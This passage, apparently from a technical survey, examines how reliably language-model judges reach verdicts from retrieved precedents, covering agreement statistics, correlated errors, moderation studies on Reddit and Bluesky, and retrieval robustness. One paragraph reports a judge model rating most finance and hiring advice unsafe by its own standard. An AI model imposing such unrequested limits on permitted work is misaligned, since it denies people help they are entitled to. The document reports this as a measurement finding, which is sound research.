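|---|---|---|
| High | High | The judges apply the case base in the same way, though they may share a mistake |
| High | Low | The judges give the same precedents different weight, or some ignore them. With binding precedents, this should happen only when small differences in selection tip the majority |
| Low | High | The retrieved outcomes are one-sided, or the verdict comes from the policy and not the precedents |
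| Low | Low | The judges have no common idea of relevance, so adding precedents is unlikely to help until someone defines it |

The third row is the most worrying, because a team that looks only at verdicts will think its system is working. The agreement could disappear as soon as the case base gains a few decisions that went the other way.

Lopsidedness is almost unavoidable when judges select cases. Suppose a search returns 30 cases and two judges each select two, with none in common. Both judges rejected the other 26, so they agree on 87% of the cases, but kappa is −0.07.

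Legal experts reach only moderate agreement at this level. For *LeCaRDv2* (2023), a dataset of Chinese criminal cases, 41 experts who had passed the national legal qualification exam rated the relevance of 30 past cases to each query case. Kappa for overall relevance was 0.52. In *Legal Case Document Similarity* (2022), three experts rated the similarity of pairs of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.49. In both studies, the experts disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance.

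The experts in the second study gave a lower rating when two cases had similar facts but ended differently because the court had addressed different legal questions. A judge can't compare outcomes when the target case is undecided. Agreement in actual use could therefore be lower than 0.49, or higher if comparing outcomes caused some of the experts' disagreement.

### Stable judges and persistent errors

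Language models often agree with themselves much more than with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same responses three times at temperature zero, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Alpha between the study's two judges was 0.63. The gap was wider in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), where a model marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the model's agreement with its own reruns was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its agreement with human annotators was only 0.08 under strict matching and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. The human annotators also disagreed a lot with each other, which accounts for some of the model's low agreement with them.

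The best evidence that a stable answer can be wrong comes from *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Models judged whether a contract supported a given statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Each model answered each question twelve times, three times in each of four forms. The forms varied which other statements the model could see, how many answers it had to give and in what order, but the contract and the target statement stayed the same. The table covers 93 contracts with one statement each. Jev is a system built for multiple-choice questions about a shared document, and the others are general language models.

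| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 67 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 66 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 70 | 6 |

Jev was the most stable of the four judges, but its stable answers were the least often correct, at 80% compared with 92% for Sonnet. In a separate test, the researchers sent the same request twelve times for each of 30 statements. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, but five of its 30 answers were wrong.

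Repeating the question and taking a vote doesn't help with errors like these. On the 93 contracts, a majority vote over three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues scored answers against the dataset's existing labels, so a few of the persistent errors may be mistakes in the labels. But 13 of Jev's 17 followed the same pattern, with Jev saying that the contract mentioned something it didn't. A judge that works from precedents could make a similar mistake by reading a ruling into a past case that never addressed the question.

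Asking a judge for its reasons may not expose such errors. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that compared pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a model chose the better response or declared a tie on each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality. People then read a sample of the models' written rationales, without seeing the responses, and said which verdict each rationale supported. When the model's verdict disagreed with the human label, these readers identified the model's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human one from 2%.

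Wrong verdicts usually came with coherent arguments, so checking that a rationale fits its verdict will catch muddled judges but miss most mistaken ones. Requesting rationales didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. It raised the average score slightly when the model judged all five criteria in one call and lowered it slightly when the model judged them separately.

### Judges with different standards

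Disagreement between judges varies greatly with the question. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six models the same chatbot responses and asked yes-or-no questions about each. One set of 300 user queries asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. Another set of 56 concerned violence, self-harm and other overt dangers. The English results include:

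| Question about the response | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, raw agreement is 90% in both sets, but alpha is 0.19 for the advice set and 0.78 for the other. Nearly all the advice got the same label, so the judges could agree often there even if they couldn't tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones.

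Agreement on the safety of advice varied little across English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Raw agreement was 74% to 79%, and alpha was slightly below zero in every language. Much of the disagreement probably comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges rated most of it safe. The judges therefore disagree about what the standard requires, which alpha alone can't distinguish from carelessness. A precedent on whether language models may give such advice might settle the disagreement.

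Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how well each judge agreed with itself across machine translations of the same exchange into the other five languages, which is a harder test than an identical rerun. On the safety of advice, Haiku had the lowest raw agreement with itself (80%) but the highest alpha (0.58). Cohere's Command-A repeated its verdict 99% of the time but had an alpha of 0.09. GPT-4o mini never varied its verdict, so its alpha is undefined because the disagreement expected by chance is zero.

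Comparing the rankings implied by judges' graded scores shows whether the judges differ only in strictness, because a strict judge and a lenient one would still put the responses in the same order. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges had an alpha of 0.55 on whether a text matched its topic, and the average correlation between their rankings was nearly the same, at 0.57. Strictness therefore wasn't the main problem, and recalibrating the scores would not have fixed the disagreement.

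Agreement can also look much higher when researchers measure it on averages. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models graded answers to magistrate-level legal tasks and ranked the competing systems almost identically, with a concordance of 0.98 out of 1. Each system's average covers many answers, so disagreements about single answers can cancel out. Agreement on averages is enough for choosing which system to buy, but it doesn't show that judges would agree on a single verdict, such as whether a customer gets a refund.

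### Shared errors

Agreement between several judges is strong evidence that they are right only if they make their mistakes independently, and language models often don't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement would occur without any shared training, because certain wrong answers are more attractive than others, but the cause makes no difference to anyone relying on a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same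 wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

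The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators chose it. On contested items that majority may have been slim, so some of the models' unanimous "errors" were probably defensible. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are still correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56,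 both would be wrong on about 4.8%, so each would share more than half of the other's errors.

The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A panel can also be useful when its judges overlap heavily. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online products, 21 judge configurations had an effective number of only 2.6, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

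Human panels seem to overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones on the same items. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best models agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with the human labels (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label differed. In more than half of those, the models preferred one response and the annotator chose a tie. One annotator assigned each label and a second person reviewed it, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't tell how often another careful person would have agreed with the models.

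Precedents add another source of shared error. If five models receive the same three retrieved cases, one bad precedent can mislead all of them. A panel meant to catch such mistakes should include at least one judge that uses precedents from a separate search, or the policy alone.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Agreement with a human label has a ceiling, which depends on how well people agree with each other. Suppose that 60 of every 100 careful reviewers would approve a certain request, and the reference label comes from one of them, chosen at random. The best that any judge can do is approve, which matches the label 60% of the time. If half the cases in a test are like this and reviewers are unanimous on the rest, no judge can expect to score above 80%. A model at 78% would be close to perfect by that measure, while the same score on a test with unanimous reviewers would mean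 that it got more than a fifth of the cases wrong. (Whether the other 40 reviewers are mistaken, and how to score a divided verdict, are questions for later sections.)

A study should therefore measure human agreement before it evaluates the model. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.97. If a model's ratings differ substantially from human ratings this consistent, noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain the difference.

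Where people agree less, a model's agreement with them is best compared with their agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judged whether submissions relied on memorised laws. Its kappa with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This comparison slightly favours the model, because combining five opinions removes some of the noise that lowers agreement between two individuals. Comparing the model with one expert at a time is fairer, and across the paper's judging tasks those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. On this evidence, the model disagreed with the experts about as much as they disagreed with each other.

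## Reproducing a community's past decisions

A community's past decisions can serve as an answer key. Researchers hide some of the decisions, supply others as precedents, and count how often a judge reproduces the hidden ones. Chen and Zhang used this test to compare case law grounding, their procedure of retrieval, selection and verdict, with the more usual approach of giving the judge written rules.

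### The procedure and the data

One test comment invites Reddit users to a Discord server for a Roblox game. For each test comment, the software fetches the 15 nearest past comments, and the judge decides, yes or no, whether each should count as a precedent. The most common outcome among the selected precedents becomes the verdict. When the judge was a language model (GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model), it received a separate prompt for each of the 15 cases and never gave a verdict of its own.

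The moderation data came from three Reddit communities, r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, whose moderators had kept or removed each comment. People on r/AmItheAsshole ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, but the task was only to decide whether a comment should stay up.

The other data were toxicity ratings of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Earlier research had found that these ratings depend on whether the rater often sees toxic content and whether they have ever been a target of it. Chen and Zhang therefore treated people who had seen it but never been a target as one group, and people who had experienced both as another. They used each group's average rating of a post, rounded to the nearest whole number, as the right answer for that group.

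The 95 participants were 35 Reddit users who frequented the communities and 60 crowd workers who fitted the toxicity groups. Each judged ten cases, either with precedents or with written rules. The rules were the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, the criteria the original raters had used. Participants given rules ticked the ones they thought applied and then made their own decision.

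### Gains over written rules

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the judges were with precedents than with rules. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if precedents and rules worked equally well.

| Group | Gain for people | p | Gain for the model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, never a target | 16.7 | 0.010 | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| Toxicity: seen and a target | 19.1 | 0.019 | 20.8 | 0.006 |
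| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 0.045 | 23.9 | 0.011 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 0.029 | 32.9 | 0.006 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 0.721 | 10.6 | 0.229 |

Precedents did better in every group, and in four of the five the difference was statistically significant for both people and the model. The human results for single groups are fragile, though. The r/Coronavirus comparison used one batch of ten comments, with a target of three people per condition. That makes 30 decisions per condition, so the gain of 23.3 points amounts to seven decisions. Running five tests also makes a false positive more likely. Under Holm's correction, at most one of the human results would remain significant, while all four of the model's would. Precedents still probably made some difference to people, since all five groups showed a gain and four of the p-values were small.

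Chen and Zhang then ran the model on further cases that no participant had judged, and precedents did significantly better than rules in all six groups. (They couldn't find participants for the sixth group, people who had neither seen much toxic content nor been a target of it.) The gain was 30.0 points for r/Games, close to the first result, but only 9.2 for r/Coronavirus, less than half its first result.

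Part of the toxicity gain may come from how the answer key was built. If five raters give a post 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 2.6, which rounds to a correct answer of 3, a rating none of them chose. Past cases carry these averaged ratings, so copying them helps a judge land near the middle of the scale, while a judge working from rules has to rely on their own sense of what a 3 means. Moderation decisions don't have this problem, and the gains in r/Coronavirus and r/Games were about as large, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

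Chen and Zhang suggest that the original null result for r/AmItheAsshole comes from the cases themselves. Some comments there are long and detailed, so the search may match them on details that don't matter. A past comment can also be relevant even though moderators removed it for an unrelated reason. This explanation is plausible, but the larger test found a significant gain of 13.3 points for the model in the same community, so the null result may partly reflect a small sample.

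### How many cases to retrieve

Each extra case adds reading time. With a window of 15, a participant had up to 160 texts to read in a session of 30 to 45 minutes, or about 11 to 17 seconds for each. Reading more cases also exposes a team of moderators to many more harmful posts.

To find out whether fewer cases would be enough, Chen and Zhang compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases. They took the selections that judges had made from 15 cases and dropped any that a smaller window would have excluded, rather than rerunning the experiment for each size. This works well for the model, which considered each case in a separate prompt, but is less reliable for people, who might have been less selective if they had seen only three cases.

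Accuracy usually rose as the window grew and then levelled off. It levelled off at around three cases for the toxicity group that had never been a target and around five for r/Coronavirus, while r/Games was still improving at ten. In r/AmItheAsshole, accuracy rose and then fell. With very small windows, accuracy sometimes dropped before it recovered. None of the differences between neighbouring window sizes was statistically significant, so these curves are suggestive at best. Chen and Zhang think the plateau depends on how densely past cases surround the new one. A team could find its own plateau only by testing on cases with known answers.

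Two reference lines help interpret these curves. The *nearest-neighbour* line shows the accuracy of selecting every retrieved case, so subtracting it from the judge's accuracy gives what the judge's selection adds. The *oracle* line shows the best accuracy any selection could achieve. It counts a decision as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the right outcome, because selecting that case alone would give the right answer.

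At small windows the oracle line is informative, since it shows how often the search returned nothing that could lead to the right verdict. At larger ones it says very little about the quality of the search. Suppose that half of all past comments were removals and that the search picked cases at random. The chance that at least one of k cases has the right outcome is

1 − 0.5^k

which is 50% for one case, 88% for three, 97% for five and more than 99.99% for 15. Even on a five-point scale with evenly spread ratings, 15 random cases would contain the right one 96% of the time. An oracle line near 100% is therefore what we should expect from a large window, whether or not the retrieved cases are relevant.

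### Does binding force matter?

The same arithmetic shows that binding precedents may constrain a judge only weakly. A window of 15 precedents nearly always contains both outcomes, so a judge who has already decided to remove a comment can select the removals and ignore the rest. The model could do this easily because its prompt included the outcome of each past case.

There is some evidence that people don't simply pick precedents to match their opinions. After participants selected precedents, the software counted the selected outcomes to reach a verdict, and participants also gave their own decision, which the precedents didn't constrain. Both verdicts were based on the same people and retrieved cases. If participants had simply picked precedents to match their opinions, the two verdicts would nearly always have coincided. But in the four groups where binding precedents had produced significant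 gains, participants' own decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions under the rules.

Chen and Zhang conclude that binding force is important, but their evidence is weaker than it appears because they compared each version with the rules, not with the other version. A significant gain for one version and a non-significant gain for the other don't establish a significant difference between them.

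In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed. Participants' own decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions under the rules (p = 0.020), while the vote count was only 3.3 points more accurate. Participants apparently learned something from the past comments that the vote count did not capture, which fits the explanation that relevant comments often had the wrong outcome.

The first version of the study, which Chen and Zhang released in 2023, had a similar result with 156 crowd workers. The two tasks were moderating Reddit comments and judging who was at fault in r/AmItheAsshole posts.

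| Basis of the verdict | Moderation | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Past cases, person decides | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| Past cases, selected outcomes decide | 61.7% | 59.2% |

These figures are low because the researchers deliberately chose cases on which the nearest-neighbour method was right no more than half the time. The test is therefore hard, but it isn't a fair measure of how much selection adds to nearest neighbours in general.

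The final study has no such comparison for models, because the 15 cases together exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo chose precedents for their relevance or to support a verdict it had already reached. Hiding the outcomes until the model has chosen its precedents would be a simple way to test this.

### Accuracy and equal treatment

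A judge can reproduce most of a community's decisions and still treat similar cases differently. Suppose 100 hidden decisions include 20 removals of nearly identical Discord invitations. One judge leaves all 20 invitations up and gets everything else right. Another leaves ten up, removes the other ten, and makes ten scattered errors elsewhere. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first treats the invitations alike.

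If the moderators had removed ten of those invitations and kept ten, their decisions would conflict in the formal sense. Any system that treated the invitations alike would get half of them wrong, and a system that copied the moderators' inconsistency would score higher.

The 2023 version measured agreement between people, which is closer to equal treatment, though it compares several judges on one case rather than one judge on several cases. For moderation, the median Fleiss' kappa among five annotators was −0.11 with rules and 0.33 with binding precedents. For the posts about personal conflicts, it was −0.13 with rules and 0.13 with binding precedents. But agreement on which cases were precedents was no better than chance, with kappas of −0.07 for moderation and −0.04 for personal conflicts.

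One-sided search results can produce this pattern, so some of the increase in kappa may come from the search rather than from a shared understanding of the community's norms.

### How good is the answer key?

The test treats past decisions as correct, but moderators sometimes disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators took opposing actions. The communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the share may be lower elsewhere. But the count misses cases that only one moderator reviewed and a second would have decided differently.

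In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and most of these were removals that the human reversed. For those reversals, a dataset that stored the first action would have the opposite outcome from one that stored the last. When one human overruled another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, which is some reason to prefer the last action. Alipour and colleagues used the last action, and found that language models reproduced it less well in disputed cases than in undisputed ones.

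Some outcomes also have little to do with the comment itself. Almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. A harmless comment that was removed along with its thread would make a misleading precedent and an unfair test question.

Random mistakes in the record lower everyone's score. Systematic ones are worse for this test, because the precedents and the hidden answers come from the same moderators. If a bot removed every comment containing a certain word, a precedent-based judge would learn to do the same and get credit for it, while a judge that applied the written rules correctly would lose points. The test is therefore acceptable for measuring how well a judge predicts what the moderators would do, but it is a poor measure of whether the judge's decisions are right. Yao and colleagues point out that Chen and Zhang assume correctly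 labelled precedents, and newer models do follow wrong labels.

Chen and Zhang also split the cases at random rather than by date, so some "past" cases could be later than the target. A deployed system has only earlier decisions to work with, and would do worse if norms had shifted since those decisions.

### Newer models and larger case bases

Recent studies fill some of these gaps. Chen and Zhang compared precedents with rules, but many systems would use both. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested what precedents add when the model already has the rules. They used Jev, the multiple-choice system from the contract study, and Laya, an open-source system of the same type. The precedents were the five most similar past cases. They were non-binding, a condition Chen and Zhang couldn't run with a model. To be right, a system had to name the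 violated rule or correctly say that there was none.

| Test | Jev: rules | Jev: rules and precedents | Laya: rules | Laya: rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Non-binding precedents can clearly help a model, but how much depends on the model and the data. The Reddit figures are modest in absolute terms, because half of the comments broke no rule and a system that always predicted "no violation" would score 50%.

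In the six large communities, Jev did even better, at 72.5%, when it had precedents and no written rules. In that condition, it could choose only among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, plus "no rules broken", so it had fewer possible wrong answers, and the higher score doesn't show that the written rules were harmful. When Mazzoni and Failla also gave it the text of those same rules, it scored nearly the same, 71.1%.

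*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the judge from the selection step. Its system for the social media platform Xiaohongshu turns each post into a structured summary and retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Each past case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote only if the new post meets it. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer, whereas Chen and Zhang's procedure would follow the nearest case.

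The researchers tested it on posts about antagonism between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Accuracy again levelled off as the window grew. Recall for safe posts (the share of them that the system recognised as safe) rose from 76% with four cases to 88% with 16, and was 87% with 24. The plateau came later than in most of Chen and Zhang's groups, perhaps because a vote without a judge needs more cases to outweigh the irrelevant ones.

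Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the policy changes. New exceptions changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. After the researchers updated the labels in the library, their system's average recall over the four risk levels fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. The best competing system's recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

The method needs no retraining, but someone still has to find the affected precedents and decide them again. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in a library of 40,000 would be affected.

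## Changing which precedents are retrieved

A verdict should not depend on which of several equally relevant past cases the search happened to return. The accuracy tests above usually use only one retrieved set per target case, so they can't detect this dependence. To measure it, a tester keeps the target case fixed, changes the retrieved set and counts how often the verdict changes.

Repeating a search normally returns the same cases, so the tester has to create the variation. One way is to delete a random fifth of the case base before each search, which imitates a company with a slightly different customer history. Another is to draw each set of precedents at random from the 30 nearest cases, although some of those may be much less relevant than others.

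### The flip rate

Suppose that a share p of the draws end in approval. The *flip rate* is the chance that two draws picked at random have different verdicts:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

It is 0 if every draw has the same verdict and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the draws split evenly.

Say a model approves the Steam request in 7 of 10 retrieval draws. The flip rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but part of that is repeat variation. To estimate that part, the tester runs the model ten times on one fixed set of precedents and gets nine approvals, a flip rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The remaining 0.24 is due to retrieval. We would expect these figures if three quarters of the possible sets gave the request a 90% chance of approval and the rest gave it a 10% chance.

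The fixed set may be unusual, though. If the tester had picked a set that gave an even chance of approval, repeat variation would be 0.50 and retrieval would seem to have a negative effect. Repeating the test with several fixed sets and averaging their flip rates is safer. Subtracting that average from the flip rate when sets vary leaves twice the variance in approval rates between sets, which is zero only if every set gives the same chance of approval.

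Averaging the disagreement between reruns from before and after an edit also corrects the excess flip rate. In the earlier example, where a request's chance of approval rose from one half to one, the excess was zero. Reruns never disagree after that edit, so averaging lowers the baseline from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the excess to 0.25. Yorke (2026) used this kind of baseline in *Behind Aggregate Scores* to study the instructions given to a judge.

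Ten draws are too few for firm conclusions about one request. A model with an 80% chance of approval under every set could easily produce seven approvals in one batch and nine in the other. Small samples also make the formula's result slightly too low. The tester can correct this by multiplying the result by n ÷ (n − 1) for n draws, which raises 0.24 to 0.27 in the example. Averaging over many requests gives a much more reliable figure.

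Changes in accuracy are a poor substitute for the flip rate. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. After one change to the instructions, the share of prompts with a different outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher than in reruns with the original instructions. The overall score fell by only 4.09 points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Most studies of retrieval report only accuracy or a similar average, so many changed verdicts probably go unreported.

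### What to vary

| What varies | How to vary it | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Replace some cases with others that are about as relevant | Number, order and mix of outcomes |
| Number | Retrieve five cases, then ten | Case base and similarity measure |
| Order | Shuffle the same cases | The cases themselves |
| Similarity measure | Search with a different embedding model | Case base and number |
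| Balance of outcomes | Replace a denial with an equally relevant approval | Number and order |
| Distracting cases | Add a case that resembles the target in wording but not in the facts that matter | The relevant cases |

Switching to a different similarity measure usually changes which precedents are retrieved, their order and their balance all at once, so testing the switch shows how much the choice of search matters but not which of these changes is responsible.

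### Order and number

Early language models were very sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Zhao et al. found in 2021 that reordering alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, as *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Lu et al. (not the group behind *CaseLaw*) found in 2022 that a poor order could reduce accuracy to nearly chance.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of the order of examples with the effect of which examples are chosen. They gave 15 models, most of them small, ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so order mattered almost as much as choice. The spread across orders implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten orders, which is much less than the older figures. But they used each set for every test question,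 whereas a precedent-based system retrieves new examples for each target.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also found only minor order effects in its classification tasks. Order can still have a large effect on single cases when its average effect is small. In one illustration from *OptiSeq* (2025), Llama 3 8B was given the same three examples in all six possible orders and got a tool-use task right in three of those orders. That is a flip rate of 0.5, the maximum, but it is not a typical result.

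*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of newer models. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions, with between 5 and 100 retrieved documents in three orders. The documents were sources of information, not precedents. The order score is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of a model's performance across the orders, averaged over questions. The size score is the share of comparisons in which a model did at least as well with more documents as with any smaller number.

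Every model scored above 75% on both measures, which Cao and colleagues call surprisingly good, but these scores are less reassuring for single decisions. If an answer is right under two orders and wrong under the third, the order score for that question is only 6%. An average of 75% could therefore mean that about a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong. But the scores don't subtract repeat variation, so some of those switches would have happened even if the order had stayed the same.

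The way a system delivers the documents also affects robustness. Claude models became more robust when the documents arrived as the result of a tool call, while GPT and Qwen models became less robust when they could choose whether to make the call. A team should test the setup it plans to use.

In Chen and Zhang's study, larger retrieval windows mostly raised accuracy, though the pattern varied by group. When precedents are binding, a larger window can also lower the flip rate. Suppose that 60% of the relevant past cases are approvals, that each search returns a random sample of them, and that the decider selects every case returned. With three cases, most are approvals in 65% of searches, which gives a flip rate of 0.46. With 15 cases, most are approvals in 79% of searches, and the flip rate falls to 0.34.

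### Which cases the search finds

Different search methods can return very different precedents. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) compared two standard word-matching methods, TF-IDF and BM25, on a collection of Indian court cases. On average, TF-IDF found 57% of the relevant past cases in its top ten results and BM25 found 22%, so at least 35% of the relevant cases appeared only in TF-IDF's list. The comparison did not measure how many verdicts would have changed.

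*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) did measure the effect on decisions. Its system decides whether an image violates a policy, using past images with explanations of why they did or didn't. The table shows how much F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, improved over the same model without precedents.

| How the system retrieved precedents | Gain in F1 |
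|---|---|
| Nearest caption, however distant | 0.112 |
| Captions above a similarity of 0.8 | 0.170 |
| Images above a similarity of 0.7 | 0.190 |
| Images above a similarity of 0.8 | 0.214 |

Comparing images worked better than comparing captions, perhaps because captions leave out details. Refusing to use distant precedents helped by a similar amount, which supports the similarity thresholds in *CaseLaw*. The models are old, so the size of these gains may differ with newer ones.

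Better retrieval doesn't always make much difference to the final answer. In *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote German law exam essays with the help of retrieved statutes. The share of relevant provisions that the search found varied nearly threefold between setups, but no setup raised a model's score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. Even supplying the statutes cited in the reference solution raised scores by only two to six points. Retrieval may matter more for a refund decision, which may depend on a single precedent, than for an essay, which covers many issues and loses few points for one missing provision.

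In legal judgment prediction, *GLARE* (2025) reports a larger effect. Removing the module that supplies reasoning from precedents cut the system's accuracy in predicting criminal charges from 89.7% to 80.0%. This shows that the precedents helped, but not whether a different, equally good set would have led to the same predictions.

### Similar cases with one-sided outcomes

Retrieving the most similar cases can make decisions worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) showed models past moderation decisions from the social media platform Bluesky and asked them to judge new posts. The researchers chose ten past posts for each category of violation, in one of three ways. The table gives the false-positive rate across ten models on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe.

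| How the researchers chose the examples | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Most typical of each category | 13.6% |
| At random from each category | 17.2% |
| Most similar to the new post | 28.7% |

False accusations of rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the similar examples led models to match superficial cues.

The balance of outcomes among the examples may be just as important. The similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the ten safe examples came from a collection of posts by verified organisations such as news outlets. A model judging a harmless joke would therefore see the violations that most resembled it and few, if any, harmless jokes. The researchers also split the examples across several prompts and flagged a post if any of them produced an unsafe verdict, which gave models several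 chances to wrongly flag a harmless post. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception and flagged fewer than 6% of the posts under all three methods.

Class-RAG, a moderation system that researchers at Meta described in 2024, avoids this kind of imbalance by retrieving the nearest safe examples as well as the nearest unsafe ones. That seems sensible when precedents are non-binding. With binding precedents, retrieving equal numbers of each would make every vote a tie unless the decider rejected some of the cases.

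There seem to be no studies that vary only the balance of outcomes among the retrieved cases. A direct test would be worthwhile because Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier work in which models favoured whichever label was most common among the examples they were given. A tester could take five retrieved cases, three of them denials, and replace one denial with an equally relevant approval.

Cases that look relevant but aren't may also do more harm than plainly irrelevant ones. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cuconasu et al. in which irrelevant documents that the search ranked highly were more harmful than random documents, which sometimes improved accuracy. A test that adds only random cases to the prompt could therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

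Testing with only close matches can overstate the effect of precedents. Yao and colleagues found that switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the precedents were near-copies of the request, but by 9 points when they came from another request. The precedents in a retrieval test should be about as close to their target requests as those retrieved in actual use.

### When a changed verdict is a fault

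A verdict should change when the search finds a more relevant precedent that supports the opposite verdict. Suppose the Steam case base gains a case in which a customer owned a game for ten days, played it for four hours, lost the co-op mode and got a refund. Our customer has a stronger claim on both dimensions, so the precedent requires approval. A model that had relied on the 120-hour denial should change its answer. But if the search replaces the 120-hour denial with a denial after 130 hours, the answer should stay the same.

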